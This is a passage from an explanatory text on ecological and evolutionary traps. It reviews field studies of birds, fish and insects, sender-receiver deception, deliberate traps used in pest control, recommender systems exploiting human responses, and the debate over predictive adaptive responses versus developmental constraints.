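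Robertson and Hutto use the longspur study as their example of an equal-preference trap. Lloyd and Martin (2005) compared chestnut-collared longspurs, which are grassland songbirds, in native habitat and in fields of a single introduced plant. Males arrived and females began laying at about the same time in both habitats. But predators took more nests in the introduced vegetation, and the nestlings there grew more slowly and left the nest later and lighter. The evidence for equal preference is only that the dates did not differ significantly. A small study can easily miss a real difference, so the longspurs may have slightly preferred one habitat. It is also unclear whether the new plant changed the cues. Robertson and Hutto count the case as a change in outcome only because both habitats ended up equally attractive.

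Remeš (2003) found that arriving blackcaps settled first in a plantation of black locust, a tree introduced to Europe, and only later in natural floodplain forest. Predators then destroyed a larger share of nests in the plantation than in the forest. Settling first in the more dangerous habitat indicates a severe trap. The birds were probably responding to shrubs that came into leaf earlier in the plantation, to the food supply, or to both. Looking for early leaves would normally be sensible, but they do not predict how many predators there will be once the eggs are laid.

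### A second review

Battin's 2004 review, *When Good Animals Love Bad Habitats*, described the evidence for traps as "largely anecdotal", and Robertson and Hutto's count two years later supported this. Hale and Swearer (2016) reviewed the literature again in *Ecological traps: Current evidence and future directions*. They examined how strongly different traps affect preference and fitness, how robust the methods were, and whether researchers had collected the information needed to judge the effects on whole populations.

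Robertson and Hutto had objected mainly to poor measures of preference, but Hale and Swearer were also concerned with scale. They found that most research had measured the behavioural effects of traps in a few habitat patches close together. Such a study can show that animals choose badly between two nearby woods, but not how much of the landscape is like the worse wood, which a conservation manager needs to know.

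### Tree swallows on 40 farms

Courtois, Garant and colleagues (2021), in *Nonideal nest box selection by tree swallows breeding in farmlands*, worked on a much larger scale. They put ten nest boxes on each of 40 farms across about 10,200 square kilometres of southern Québec and monitored them from 2009 to 2018. A choice experiment was impractical over such an area, so they ranked the boxes by how swallows used them. Boxes where swallows settled early and laid eggs ranked highest, followed by those where they settled late, then those where no swallow laid. The researchers then tested which features of the surroundings were associated with a high rank, and whether the same features were associated with more hatchlings and a larger share of nestlings that fledged.

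Some of the swallows' preferences matched breeding success. They avoided boxes with a lot of forest within 100 metres, where fewer of the late settlers' nestlings fledged. In open country they preferred areas with more hay, clover and pasture, where they also bred more successfully.

Their response to food was less useful. Swallows preferred farms with more flying insects in early May, but that amount poorly predicted the amount when there were nestlings to feed. The correlation averaged 0.29 and ranged from −0.45 to 0.89 across farms. The amount of insects in early May also had no detectable relationship with breeding success. Courtois and colleagues suggest that spraying and other farm work disrupt insect numbers unpredictably between the two dates.

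The clearest mismatch involved house sparrows, which compete with swallows for nest boxes and sometimes kill them and destroy their eggs. Swallows seemed to prefer farms with more sparrows. An increase of one standard deviation in sparrow density raised the odds of a higher preference rank by about 30%, but it also raised the odds that no eggs would hatch by about 25%. Sparrows arrived in North America from Europe only in the 1850s. Courtois and colleagues suggest that swallows evolved among milder competitors, whose presence could have helped them find places with nest holes. If so, swallows are still responding to the same cue, but it now leads to a worse outcome.

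Part of this result may have a simpler explanation. The analysis left out boxes that other species occupied. If sparrows take four of the ten boxes on a farm, the same number of swallows will fill a larger share of the remaining six, and those boxes will look more popular. Both species may also be attracted to some other feature of a farm.

Swallows also used information from other swallows, preferring farms where many had bred the year before. Early settlers on such farms had slightly more hatchlings, but among late settlers a smaller share of the nestlings fledged. On farms where breeding success had been high the year before, late settlers tended to do better and early settlers slightly worse. Courtois and colleagues note that the negative effect for early settlers could be a statistical artefact, since an exceptionally good year is usually followed by a more ordinary one.

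The study meets the first criterion by using two accepted field measures of preference, and the second by measuring breeding success, although the researchers did not measure adult or fledgling survival. It only partly meets the third. The analysis shows that some cues mislead swallows, but a bird chooses a whole farm, not a single cue, and a farm with many sparrows may have other advantages. To demonstrate a trap, the researchers would need to show that the farms swallows prefer overall are worse than the others available to them. Courtois and colleagues therefore describe mechanisms that may lead to a trap.

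### Great tits in damaged pine forest

Krams, Krama and colleagues claim to meet all three criteria in *Ecological traps: evidence of a fitness cost in a cavity-nesting bird* (2021). Foresters in Latvia traditionally put up nest boxes where insects are damaging trees, hoping that birds will eat the pests. Near the city of Daugavpils, sawfly larvae had stripped many pines of their needles. The researchers put up 72 boxes in damaged forest and 60 in healthy forest nearby, where natural nest holes were also scarce. In 2019, great tits occupied 34 of the boxes in damaged forest (47%) and 31 of those in healthy forest (52%).

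The birds laid about the same number of eggs in both kinds of forest, but those in the damaged forest raised fewer and lighter young. In the fitted model, each additional ten percentage points of dead trees reduced the odds that an egg would produce a fledgling by about 28%. No pairs in the damaged forest had a second clutch, while 17 in the healthy forest did. Sawfly larvae develop too late to feed young tits in the nest, and trees with few needles support fewer other larvae.

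This is good evidence for the second criterion, but the evidence of preference is much weaker because it is a count of occupied boxes, with no record of which forest the birds settled in first. Occupancy was similar in the two forests, which is consistent with an equal-preference trap but does not support a severe one. Almost half the boxes in the healthy forest stayed empty, which suggests that the birds in the damaged forest had a better alternative. But great tits defend territories, and some of the empty boxes may have been inside occupied ones. Whether the third criterion is met depends on how many of the empty boxes a newcomer could have used.

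### Reef fish that follow adults

Boström-Einarsson, Bonin and colleagues (2025) studied a case in which the misleading cue may be other members of the same species (*Density dependent habitat selection in response to habitat loss*). Young damselfish (*Pomacentrus moluccensis*) settle on branching corals and use the presence of adults as a sign of a good place. In 2013, an outbreak of coral-eating starfish in Kimbe Bay, Papua New Guinea, had killed most of the coral in some places and very little in others. The researchers surveyed 379 coral colonies along 49 strips of reef.

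Adults hardly ever lived on dead coral where less than half the colonies were dead. Where more than three-quarters were dead, the surviving colonies held over twice as many fish for their size as those on healthier reefs, and adults used dead and live colonies in equal numbers. Juveniles also appeared on dead coral on these reefs, mainly where adults already lived on it. The adults act as a cue for juveniles, and that cue has spread to a worse habitat, so both the cue and the outcome have changed.

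The team also ran 100 choice trials in underwater cages. Each juvenile could join an established group of 13 to 59 fish on live coral or a group of only two on another colony, which was live in half the trials and dead in the other half. Juveniles generally joined the larger group until it became very crowded. In the model, half of them would switch to the smaller group at 317 fish per square metre if its coral was live and 412 if it was dead, but the difference was not statistically significant.

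These trials show that crowding affects where juveniles settle. They did not test the preference that matters most for a trap, which is for dead coral with adults over uncrowded live coral without them. The evidence for that preference comes from the surveys, and on the worst reefs the live coral was crowded. Juveniles that settled on dead coral there may therefore have been avoiding competition, in which case dead coral may have been their best option.

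Boström-Einarsson and colleagues conclude that they met some but not all of the criteria. Earlier studies had found that fish of this kind survive less well on dead coral, but this study did not measure juvenile fitness in the two habitats. The number of adults fell by 54% over the next 12 months, while the number of juveniles did not change significantly. We can't tell from either figure whether the juveniles on dead coral would have done better elsewhere.

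### Sturgeon that spawn at the wrong time

The criteria need some adjustment when an animal chooses a time instead of a place. Lake sturgeon, a North American freshwater fish, begin to spawn in spring when the water reaches a certain temperature, the river's flow is falling and the moon is new. In cold water the larvae take about 30 days to start drifting downstream. That is roughly one lunar cycle, so the larvae of early spawners usually drift around the next new moon, when nights are dark. These larvae are also fairly large and travel among many other larval fish and insects, which predators eat instead.

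Warm water upsets this schedule. In one earlier study, larvae reached the drifting stage 13.5 days sooner at 18.3°C than at 15.4°C. That is almost half a lunar cycle, so larvae that would have drifted at new moon may drift close to full moon. The adults still respond to the same cues, but those cues no longer predict the same conditions a month later.

Riedy, Wassink and colleagues (2026) tested the effect on larvae in an artificial stream in *Mismatch in Chronology of Environmental Cues That Initiate Spawning Increases Predation Risk*. They raised larvae from eight families at 10°C or 18°C, which gave average lengths of 21.9 and 19.1 mm. They then released larvae into a channel with two rock bass for an hour, either in darkness or in light like that of a full moon, and among many or few other prey. They tested each family once under all eight combinations of temperature, light and prey number,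 for a total of 64 trials.

The published coefficients imply that about 69% of larvae survive when they are large, the night is dark and other prey are plentiful, as used to be the case for the young of early spawners. If warm water makes the larvae smaller, survival falls to about 58%. If the night is also moonlit, it falls to about 19%. These drops in survival meet the second criterion for one short but dangerous stage of life.

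The experiment did not test the adults' choice of when to spawn, so the evidence for the first criterion comes from field observations that they respond to temperature and the moon. The third criterion remains open, because a trap requires a better alternative and it is unclear whether late spawning is one. By the same coefficients, only about 6% of larvae survive in the conditions typical of late spawning, when they are small, the night is bright and there are few other prey. Early spawning in a warm year would still be better. But Riedy and colleagues cite earlier work in which late-spawning females had more reproductive success on average than early ones. The study makes it likely that warming harms early larvae, but does not show which spawning date would now be best.

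### Which traps researchers find

None of this research shows how common traps are. Robertson and Hutto found their 45 papers by searching for terms such as "ecological trap" and "maladaptive" and then following up the references. Researchers whose animals chose well would seldom use those terms, so the proportion of papers that demonstrate a trap doesn't indicate how often animals choose badly. Researchers may also be more likely to study places where something has visibly gone wrong, such as a lake of oil full of dead insects, and journals may be more likely to publish evidence of a harmful preference than of a sensible one.

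Researchers may also miss traps, because detecting one requires measuring preference and breeding success at the same time in several plots of each habitat, and few projects do this. Robertson and Hutto conclude only that traps are rare, hard to detect, or both. The tree swallow study is less prone to selective reporting because it includes the cues that served the birds well. But it tested many cues against two measures of success in two groups of birds, so some of the mismatches may be due to chance.

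### Losses that an animal can make up later

A choice that reduces breeding success this year may still be a good one if it helps the animal live longer. An animal that survives from one year to the next with probability s breeds in 1/(1 − s) seasons on average. Suppose birds in one habitat raise 2.0 young a year and have an annual survival of 50%, so they breed in two seasons on average and raise four young. Birds in another habitat raise only 1.6 young a year, but 60% of them survive each year, so they breed in 2.5 seasons on average and also raise four. A study that counted only each year's fledglings would find a 20% loss of fitness in the second habitat, even though birds in both habitats raise the same number of young over a lifetime.

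Most of the evidence is open to this objection. Of the 45 papers in the 2006 review, 27 measured only reproduction, six measured only survival, and one measured both. Robertson and Hutto accept that studying the whole life cycle is seldom possible, but they ask researchers to show at least that the animals do worse in one part of it.

The objection is stronger for some species than for others. It hardly applies to mayflies, because the adults die soon after laying their eggs and can't replace a clutch lost on asphalt in a later season. For tree swallows, Courtois and colleagues point out that the number of fledglings is one of the main influences on lifetime reproductive success, so compensation is possible but less likely. The objection is more serious for the great tits, because parents in the damaged forest had fewer young to feed and no second brood, which may have left them in better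 condition for the following year. Krams and colleagues did not follow them beyond one season.

Lake sturgeon live for decades and can spawn many times, but individuals tend to spawn at the same point in the season each time. If that timing no longer suits their larvae, they are likely to repeat the loss whenever they spawn, so their long lives may not help them make up for it.

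## Cues that someone else controls

Many misleading cues come from another organism that benefits from the response. Biologists call the organism that produces such a cue the *sender* and the one that responds to it the *receiver*. An asphalt road where mayflies lay their eggs is different, because the road doesn't benefit and wouldn't change if mayflies evolved to avoid asphalt.

A sender makes the receiver's problem harder. Senders whose cues draw the strongest response tend to leave the most offspring, so over many generations the cues that work best on the receiver become more common. If receivers stop responding to one version of a cue, selection favours senders that produce another.

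Mimicry is the most familiar case. Females of one kind of firefly copy the courtship flashes of other species and eat the males that come to them. A male that ignored every flash would be safe from these females but would never mate.

Robertson, Ostfeld and Keesing (2017), in *Trojan Females and Judas Goats*, distinguish mimicry from evolutionary traps because in a typical trap nobody sends the misleading cue. But they accept that a trap that people set on purpose is a form of deception. By the definition used so far, a deceived male firefly is in a trap only if another available response would serve males better on average.

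### How many deceivers a response can bear

Suppose that a receiver gains 1 by responding to an honest sender, loses 3 by responding to a deceiver, and gets nothing if it ignores them. It cannot tell the two apart. If a fraction q of senders are deceivers, the average result of responding is

(1 − q) × 1 − q × 3 = 1 − 4q

Responding therefore benefits the receiver on average as long as deceivers make up less than 25% of senders. At 10% the receiver gains 0.6 per response on average, and at 40% it loses 0.6. The break-even point depends on how the possible gain compares with the possible loss, as does the threshold for fleeing from a possible predator. If a deceiver does 99 times as much harm as an honest sender does good, responding harms the receiver on average once deceivers exceed 1% of senders.

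This explains why deception can persist at a low frequency. While deceivers are rare, receivers do best by responding, so deceivers do well and their share rises. Once that share passes 25%, receivers that ignore the cue do better. The response then becomes less common, deceivers gain less from it, and their share tends to fall. The share may swing above and below 25%, because receivers take generations to change, and it may stay much lower if deceiving reduces survival or reproduction, or if something else limits the deceivers' numbers.

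If every fighting animal signalled enormous strength and every chick signalled starvation, receivers would presumably evolve to ignore the signals, as Hurd points out in an account of honest signalling. Stuart-Fox (2005), in *Deception and the origin of honest signals*, likewise starts from the premise that signals should be reliable on average, which is why deceptive signals need explaining.

Receivers can also evolve to tell deceivers from honest senders, but they lose benefits if they sometimes reject honest ones. Suppose that a choosier receiver rejects a fraction d of deceivers and, by mistake, a fraction e of honest senders. It avoids a loss of 3qd but misses a benefit of (1 − q)e. When 10% of senders are deceivers, being choosy helps only if d is more than three times e. When 2% are, d has to be more than about 16 times e. Rare deceivers are therefore protected even if each one does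 a lot of harm. Receivers are most likely to evolve resistance when deceivers are common, when being deceived is very harmful, or when some feature clearly distinguishes deceivers from honest senders.

### Cuckoos and their hosts

A common cuckoo lays its egg in the nest of a smaller bird. The cuckoo chick pushes out the host's eggs or young, and the host parents then feed it until it is several times their own size. In 1998 Nick Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble tested how the chick gets enough food from reed warblers, which bring a single cuckoo about as much as they would bring four chicks of their own. They temporarily put a blackbird or song thrush chick, about as big as a cuckoo chick, alone in a reed warbler nest. The parents brought it less food than they bring a cuckoo, so size alone did not explain the feeding. When a loudspeaker beside the nest played a cuckoo chick's begging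 calls, the parents brought as much food as they bring a cuckoo.

A cuckoo chick's begging call is very fast and sounds like a whole brood of hungry warblers, a stronger cue than one warbler chick could produce. Warbler parents bring more food when they hear more begging, so the cuckoo chick can use its call to get more food. Responding to begging normally benefits the parents, because a warbler that ignored it would starve its own young in every nest without a cuckoo.

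Hosts also defend themselves before the cuckoo lays. In *Heterospecific alarm-call recognition in two warbler hosts of common cuckoos*, researchers placed stuffed cuckoos and sparrowhawks half a metre from the nests of two warbler species. Oriental reed warblers usually attacked the cuckoo so fiercely that the researchers had to protect the stuffed birds with a wire cage. A host that attacks a harmless bird wastes a little effort, which is much less harmful than losing its own chick by refusing to feed it. Because a false rejection in the calculation above does less harm at the earlier stage, selection can favour a stronger defence there.

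### Sensory traps in mate choice

Some courtship signals, called *sensory traps*, trigger a response that evolved for another purpose. *Choosing a mate in a high predation environment* gives the example of a cricket whose mating call closely resembles the high-pitched calls of hunting bats. A female that hears it startles and shakes her legs, which moves the leaf she is standing on and lets the male find her. Food can also be the trigger. *Nutritional condition affects tergal gland secretion and courtship success of male cockroaches* describes males that offer a sugary secretion to females at a stage when developing eggs make them especially hungry. This cue is only partly misleading, since the female does get some sugar.

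The best-known study of how females respond over evolutionary time is Macías Garcia and Ramirez (2005), *Evidence that sensory traps can evolve into honest signals*. It is about splitfins, small freshwater fish from central Mexico that bear live young. In several species, the males have a yellow band along the edge of the tail. When the tail moves, the band looks like a wriggling worm or a damselfly larva, both of which these fish eat. Such bands may have evolved independently at least six times.

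In a test of the mimicry, fish of a species without a band could choose between a real damselfly larva and the banded tail of another species. They attacked the tail before the larva, so the band was a supernormal stimulus.

The researchers then compared six species whose males ranged from having no band to having a very conspicuous one. In five-minute trials, females of every species spent more time beside males with a conspicuous band, whether it was natural or painted on. This included species whose males have no band, so the preference probably evolved before the band did. The feeding response varied among species. Both sexes readily bit banded tails in species without a conspicuous band, but the more conspicuous a species' band was, the less its females treated it as food.

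Macías Garcia and Ramirez suggest that selection separated the two responses. A female that responded less to anything small, yellow and wriggling would waste less time on tails but also miss real larvae, whereas one that could tell tails from larvae would avoid the distraction and still feed well. The separation seems to be incomplete. Females of one species ignored their own males' bands but bit the brighter bands of another species, and in pilot trials females of a different species often bit banded tails when a real larva was also present.

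### How a trap can become an honest signal

The band has drawbacks for the males that carry it. In *Ameca splendens*, a species with a conspicuous band, males kept in outdoor ponds had lost an average of 5.1 square millimetres from the edge of the tail, compared with 1.6 in females, and most of the damage was in the band. When the researchers clipped males' fins, the males that regrew more tissue lost more weight. If only males in good condition can maintain and repair a bright band, females can use it as a guide to male quality. Macías Garcia and Ramirez therefore call the band an honest signal that began as a sensory trap.

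This last step has the weakest evidence. The experiments showed that the band puts males at a disadvantage, but not that males with brighter bands are healthier or that females gain by choosing them. According to more recent theory, such a disadvantage keeps a signal honest only if a poor male would lose more than a good one by producing the same signal. The study did not compare good and poor males. The link between regrowth and weight loss came from 12 fish and was only just statistically significant (P = 0.049).

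Robertson and colleagues say that sensory traps cannot be called maladaptive, because a female's offspring inherit the trait that made their father successful. That benefit has to be weighed against what the female loses. Fissette, Buchinger and colleagues (2024) say in *Sensory trap leads to reliable communication without a shift in nonsexual responses* that female splitfins find food less efficiently when males' tails distract them from prey.

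Fissette and colleagues studied a different way out of a sensory trap, in the sea lamprey. Adult lampreys swim up rivers to spawn, and they find suitable streams partly by the smell of larvae. Sexually mature males release large amounts of one compound in that smell, which attracts females ready to spawn. These females have a week at most to find a mate before they die, so one that mistook larvae for males could lose her chance to spawn. Females tell the two apart by a second compound. Larvae release more of it than of the first, males release much less, and a spawning female loses interest when the second compound is as strong as the first.

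The researchers asked whether females that are still migrating make the same distinction. They worked at night on a Michigan river that splits around an island, above a barrier that keeps wild lampreys out. They pumped odours into one or both channels and used electronic tags to record which channel each female entered. Females were attracted both to an artificial mixture with the larval ratio of the two compounds and to one with the male ratio. When each channel carried a different mixture, they showed no significant preference.

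The researchers conclude that the signal became reliable for mating without any change in the original migratory response. That response may have persisted because the mistake does little harm during migration. Larvae live among the spawning grounds or just downstream, so either smell leads to roughly the right place. But only 31 females chose a channel in the direct comparison, too few to rule out a modest preference. When given the complete natural odours instead, migrating females preferred the larvae's, so they can evidently tell the two apart to some extent, perhaps from other compounds.

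Stuart-Fox describes such cases as the outcome of a struggle between senders and receivers that begins when deception harms the receiver. The struggle can end if a receiver like the one in the 25% example restores its average gain by distinguishing the misleading senders from the rest, as spawning lampreys do. It can also end if the response begins to bring some benefit in its new setting, as may have happened in splitfins. If neither happens and the losses continue, selection favours ignoring the cue.

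### Traps that people set for pests

People who want to reduce an animal's numbers can deliberately choose a cue to trap it. Robertson and colleagues argue that pest controllers were setting evolutionary traps long before ecologists named them, and that the theory could help make such traps more effective.

One example is the cane toad, which is invasive in Australia. Its tadpoles eat eggs and hatchlings of their own species when they detect the toads' toxin, presumably because this removes competitors. When pest controllers add an unnaturally strong dose to a pond, the tadpoles eat as many of the young as they can. For stem-boring moths, researchers identified the plant scents that attract them, then looked for plants that give off many of these scents but are poor food for the larvae. Farmers grow such plants around a crop so that the moths lay their eggs there instead. On Guam, pest controllers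 drop dead baby mice containing acetaminophen (paracetamol), which kills brown tree snakes. The snakes cannot detect the drug, so this is an equal-preference trap.

The largest case is the removal of more than 230,000 feral goats from three of the Galápagos Islands. The last few goats are very hard to find, so hunters caught females, fitted them with radio collars and released them. When the females joined other goats, the hunters followed the radio signal and shot the goats they had joined. Later the team sterilised some of these "Judas goats" and gave them hormones that kept them in heat, so that wary males came to them. Robertson and colleagues class the first version as an equal-preference trap and the second as a severe one. They credit the traps with the project's success. By their figures, ordinary hunting had already removed about 99% of the goats, but the traps mattered because earlier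 attempts had failed to remove the last 1%.

Anyone who sets a trap has to expect the animals to change. Robertson and colleagues recommend combining several cues, so that learning to avoid one is not enough to escape, and alternating cues between places or times. They also suggest saving the strongest trap for the stage where failure would matter most, as the goat hunters did.

A meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, compared how much harm different kinds of trap do. The search found 594 papers, of which 44 clearly demonstrated a trap and 27 had usable data. Some papers covered more than one species, which gave 32 entries. The average effect was a Hedges' g of 1.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.0 to 1.7. Hedges' g is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread (standard deviation) within the groups, so animals in the traps did worse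 by an average of 1.3 standard deviations. That is a large effect, but weak traps are harder to demonstrate, so the average for all traps is probably lower.

Traps caused by a more attractive cue alone did significantly more harm than those that involved a worse outcome, so Robertson and colleagues suggest that controllers concentrate on cues. They also say that severe traps do more harm than equal-preference traps. The support for this is weaker because, although the average effect was larger for severe traps, the confidence intervals overlapped and they report no separate test of the difference. All the data came from accidental traps, so finding out how well deliberate ones work would require field trials that compare treated places with untreated ones.

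### Teaching predators to ignore a scent

*Misinformation tactics protect rare birds from problem predators* (Norbury, Price and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial in New Zealand that used false cues to protect birds without killing any predators. Native shorebirds there nest on open gravel in riverbeds. Their nests are hard to see, but introduced ferrets, cats and hedgehogs find them by smell. The researchers spread bird odour before the birds arrived, so that predators would investigate it, find nothing and lose interest.

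They grouped four sites, most of them about 1,000 hectares, into two similar pairs. In 2016 they treated one site in each pair and left the other as a control. In 2017 they swapped the treatments so that a permanent difference between two sites would not be mistaken for an effect of the odour. They extracted the odour from quail, gulls and chicken feathers, mixed it with Vaseline and smeared it on stones at 300–400 points per site. They put out fresh odour every three days, from about five weeks before the first eggs until about seven weeks after.

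Cameras at the treated stones showed that ferrets and cats were very interested at first but lost interest after 12 to 18 days. When nesting began, they were spending only 5–9% as much time at the odour as they had at the start.

The researchers followed 470 nests, most of them with cameras. Plovers and wrybills, which they analysed together, hatched eggs 1.7 times as often at treated sites during the first 25 days of the season (range 1.1 to 2.7). Oystercatchers also hatched eggs 1.7 times as often, and the effect lasted 35 days. After these periods, the difference between treated and untreated sites was no longer clear. Early nests are especially valuable because they normally survive better than later ones. In Landcare Research's webinar answers, also titled *Misinformation tactics protect rare birds from problem predators*, Norbury suspects that chicks remain as vulnerable as usual once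 the effect fades, but says that nobody knows.

Several checks support the result. Differences in predator numbers between paired sites stayed the same when the treatments were swapped, so the odour had probably not driven predators away. In a separate test, predators were generally no more interested in stones with plain Vaseline than in bare stones, although hedgehogs at one site were.

Hedgehogs also pose a harder problem for the explanation, because they carried out 56% of the nest raids by mammals but had not lost interest in the odour when nesting began. Their interest rose until 18 days into the season and then fell. Norbury and colleagues attribute this to hungry animals coming out of hibernation as the birds arrived. They add that eggs are a richer food for hedgehogs, which mainly eat invertebrates, than for cats and ferrets, which mainly eat rabbits, so hedgehogs have more reason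 to keep checking.

The false odour may also have protected nests by distracting hedgehogs that had learned nothing from it. The researchers kept putting it out during nesting, so a hedgehog that still followed bird scent would have spent much of its time at empty stones. The trial cannot separate this effect from that of learning. Researchers could do so by stopping the odour when the birds arrive at some sites, and starting it only when they arrive at others.

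The evidence of learning is much better for the cats and ferrets. Before the birds came, none of the scents the researchers had put out led to food, so the predators were right to ignore them. Once nesting began, there were still about six treated stones for every nest that the researchers monitored at a site in a season. If those numbers are a fair guide, following bird scent would benefit a predator only if the food in a nest was worth more than about six times the effort of checking a stone. It may well have been, since sniffing a stone takes little effort and a clutch of eggs is a good meal. But a predator that no longer checks has little chance of discovering that some scents now lead to nests. The researchers had used the predators' ability to learn to make them undervalue a food source, which resembles a perceptual trap.

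The method works better on some predators than others. In a Finnish trial, *Protecting prey by deceiving predators*, researchers spread waterfowl odour around wetlands and put out artificial nests. Red foxes raided fewer nests where there was false odour, but raccoon dogs raided as many as before.

### Recommender systems and people

People also respond to cues that others control. A social media recommender is software that chooses what each user sees, usually by predicting what the user will click on, watch or share. The company that runs it earns more when people respond. Lerman (2026) argues in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* that such systems learn to set off fast, emotional reactions, because these are more frequent and easier to predict than considered judgements. The systems are then trained further on these reactions, which leads to more of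 the same content. Lerman traces some of the reactions to evolved tendencies, such as attending to threats and copying people of high status.

Recommenders literally select effective cues, as this argument suggests. A recommender compares many items by the responses they draw and shows more of the effective ones, as selection does among senders but far faster. It can do this without any information about why people respond. Lerman's paper presents no new data, but it cites audits that found systematic differences between algorithmic and chronological feeds, and work showing that ranking by engagement can amplify divisive content while leaving users less satisfied. Lower satisfaction is some evidence that users fare worse than they would under an available alternative, though satisfaction is not the same as biological fitness.

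There is less evidence that the responses go wrong because they evolved in a different environment. Lerman describes the MusicLab experiment, in which people chose among songs by unknown artists, ranked by earlier downloads. A few songs dominated each run, but they differed between runs, and their success had little to do with their quality. This shows how ranking and feedback can mislead people, but a habit of looking at the top of a list first is enough to produce the result.

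Yong, Lim and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard in *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition*. They argue that anxiety or stress indicates a mismatch only if conditions also differ from those in which the response evolved, in a way that makes it misfire. Otherwise, it could be a normal reaction to a real threat or rival. Constant exposure to exaggerated signs of other people's status is a plausible example of a mismatch. Lerman reports that heavier use of digital platforms is associated with poorer mental health, but acknowledges that researchers still dispute whether social media is the cause. To show that recommenders exploit an evolved response, a study would have to vary the suspected cue while holding the rest of the feed constant, then measure both what people choose and how they fare.

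## Early-life forecasts that turn out wrong

Meadow voles born in autumn have thicker coats than those born in spring. According to *Current Thoughts on Maternal Nutrition and Fetal Programming of the Metabolic Syndrome*, the foetus responds to a signal from its mother about day length. The thick coat becomes useful only after birth, when winter comes. A mother kept under lamps that imitated spring would presumably have thin-coated pups even if winter were approaching.

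The vole's coat is a *predictive adaptive response*, a developmental change made early in life that benefits the animal only if later conditions match the forecast. "Forecast" is a metaphor, since selection favoured young that developed this way because short days had usually come before cold weather. The risk is greater than with most of the cues described so far, because the outcome comes long after the cue and the animal may be unable to reverse the change.

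Poor early conditions can also do lasting harm without causing a wrong forecast. In a *developmental constraint*, or silver-spoon effect, a bad start lowers later performance whatever the later conditions are. Biologists and medical researchers have argued for two decades over whether wrong forecasts or developmental constraints explain why people and animals with a hard early life often do badly as adults.

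### From heart disease to weather forecasts

The argument began in 1989, when the British epidemiologist David Barker and his colleagues reported that people who had been small and thin at birth had the highest risk of heart disease. Kuzawa (2018) recalls in *Which environments matter in studies of early life developmental plasticity?* that this went against the conventional view of heart disease as a disease of excess. Animal experiments soon confirmed that restricting a foetus's nutrients produces similar diseases in adulthood.

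Barker and Nicholas Hales then proposed the *thrifty phenotype hypothesis*. When a foetus receives too little food, it saves resources partly by limiting the growth of its pancreas, which makes insulin. This helps it survive until birth and through infancy, but leaves it prone to diabetes later, especially if food becomes plentiful.

The biologist Patrick Bateson compared such development to a weather forecast, because the young organism responds to signs of what its surroundings will be like. Peter Gluckman and Mark Hanson developed the idea further, and *Predictive adaptive responses and human evolution* (Gluckman, Hanson and Spencer, 2005) defined predictive adaptive responses as those that mainly improve fitness at a later stage of development and need not bring any immediate advantage. On this view, a small baby's thrifty metabolism would suit adult life in a poor environment, and the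 baby later becomes ill because it grows up in a rich one.

Treating the thrifty phenotype as a forecast of adult conditions changed the original hypothesis more than the shared vocabulary suggests. Lea, Tung and colleagues (2018), in *Developmental plasticity*, regard the original as a hypothesis about constraints, because evidence that people benefit from matching early and adult nutrition is limited. In a later reply to critics, *Developmental plasticity research in evolution and human health*, they add that constraint models also assume natural selection, since a foetus that sacrifices part of its pancreas to stay alive does better than one that cannot. The constraint and forecast accounts therefore differ over whether the benefit comes in early life or adulthood, and over what happens to a badly nourished child who later eats well. Plenty is harmful if the child's body has prepared for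 scarcity, but if the child has simply had a bad start, better food later should help, or at least do no special damage.

Developmental responses to early conditions can create an evolutionary trap of the kind described so far only if the forecast account is correct. One wrong forecast isn't enough, since a vole that grows a thick coat before an unusually mild winter is merely unlucky. A developmental rule becomes a trap when early conditions are no longer followed by matching later ones across the population, as might happen in a country that goes from hunger to abundance within a generation.

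### How stable the world has to be

A forecast can fail because the early cue was wrong at the time or because conditions changed afterwards. In the warm-or-cold example used earlier, following a cue was worthwhile only if the cue was right more than about 58% of the time. Suppose the early cue indicates the current state correctly 90% of the time, and the environment has a 5% chance of switching each year. An animal that matures after one year will have the right phenotype 86% of the time, but one that matures after 20 years will have it only 55% of the time. That is below the 58% threshold, so the slower-maturing animal would do better as a generalist.

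In *The evolution of predictive adaptive responses in human life history*, Nettle, Frankenhuis and Rickard (2013) worked out when selection would favour earlier reproduction after a hard start in life in a long-lived species. They distinguished two kinds of forecast. In an *external* forecast, early hardship indicates that the surroundings will be harsh later in life. Selection favours early reproduction on this basis only if early cues are highly accurate and conditions are almost perfectly correlated from one year to the next.

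An *internal* forecast concerns the animal's own body. Early hardship does lasting damage, so the animal's health is likely to fail sooner wherever it lives, and it gains by breeding before that happens. The forecast doesn't require stable surroundings, but it does require early experience to account for a substantial part of the differences in adult survival. It therefore depends on a constraint, which is the lasting damage itself.

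Del Giudice (2014), in *Life history plasticity in humans*, replied that the predictive value of early cues depends on how conditions are structured over time. If conditions each year depend only on the year before, a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring years falls to about one in a million for years 20 years apart. If instead half of the variation in danger comes from lasting differences between places and half from random differences between years, the correlation between any two years in the same place is 0.5, even 20 years apart. Early experience would then be a moderately good guide to adult life.

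A cue that averages several years is even more reliable. In the second example, one year's conditions correlate 0.71 with the lasting quality of a place, and the average of three years correlates 0.87. In human pregnancy, the mother's body may provide such a cue by reflecting her nutrition over a long period. Wells (2007), in *Environmental Quality, Developmental Plasticity and the Thrifty Phenotype*, compares four models of what the foetus responds to, and two of them (his own and Kuzawa's) emphasise this kind of long-term information about the past.

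Frankenhuis, Nettle and Dall (2019), in *A case for environmental statistics of early life effects*, add that an animal gains by committing itself early only if staying flexible has a disadvantage. Otherwise it could wait and respond to adult conditions when they arrived. In some models, switching late reduces survival or fertility, and in others a specialised body takes a long time to build. They also suggest that social conditions are better candidates for forecasting than many physical ones, because social conditions may vary over evolutionary time but stay fairly stable within a lifetime.

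### Two definitions and four baboons

For years, researchers tested these ideas without agreeing on exactly what each one predicted. Malani, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2022), in *Seeing the Future*, supplied formal definitions. Let e₀ be the quality of the environment during development, e₁ its quality in adulthood and y₁ the adult outcome, such as fertility. There is a developmental constraint if

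∂y₁/∂e₀ > 0

which means that the adult outcome improves as early quality rises and everything else in the model stays the same.

The definition of a predictive adaptive response has more steps. The organism develops as if it expected its adult environment to have the same quality as its early one. The lower the expected quality, the more its body suits poor conditions, and a body of that kind does worse as the adult environment gets better. Together these steps imply that

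∂y₁/∂|e₁ − e₀| < 0

so the adult outcome gets worse as the gap between early and adult conditions widens, in either direction.

Four imaginary female baboons illustrate why the two effects are hard to separate. Each female had either 40 or 20 mm of rain a month in her first year, and has either 40 or 20 mm a month now. The last three columns show how many of ten infants would survive if only one effect applied.

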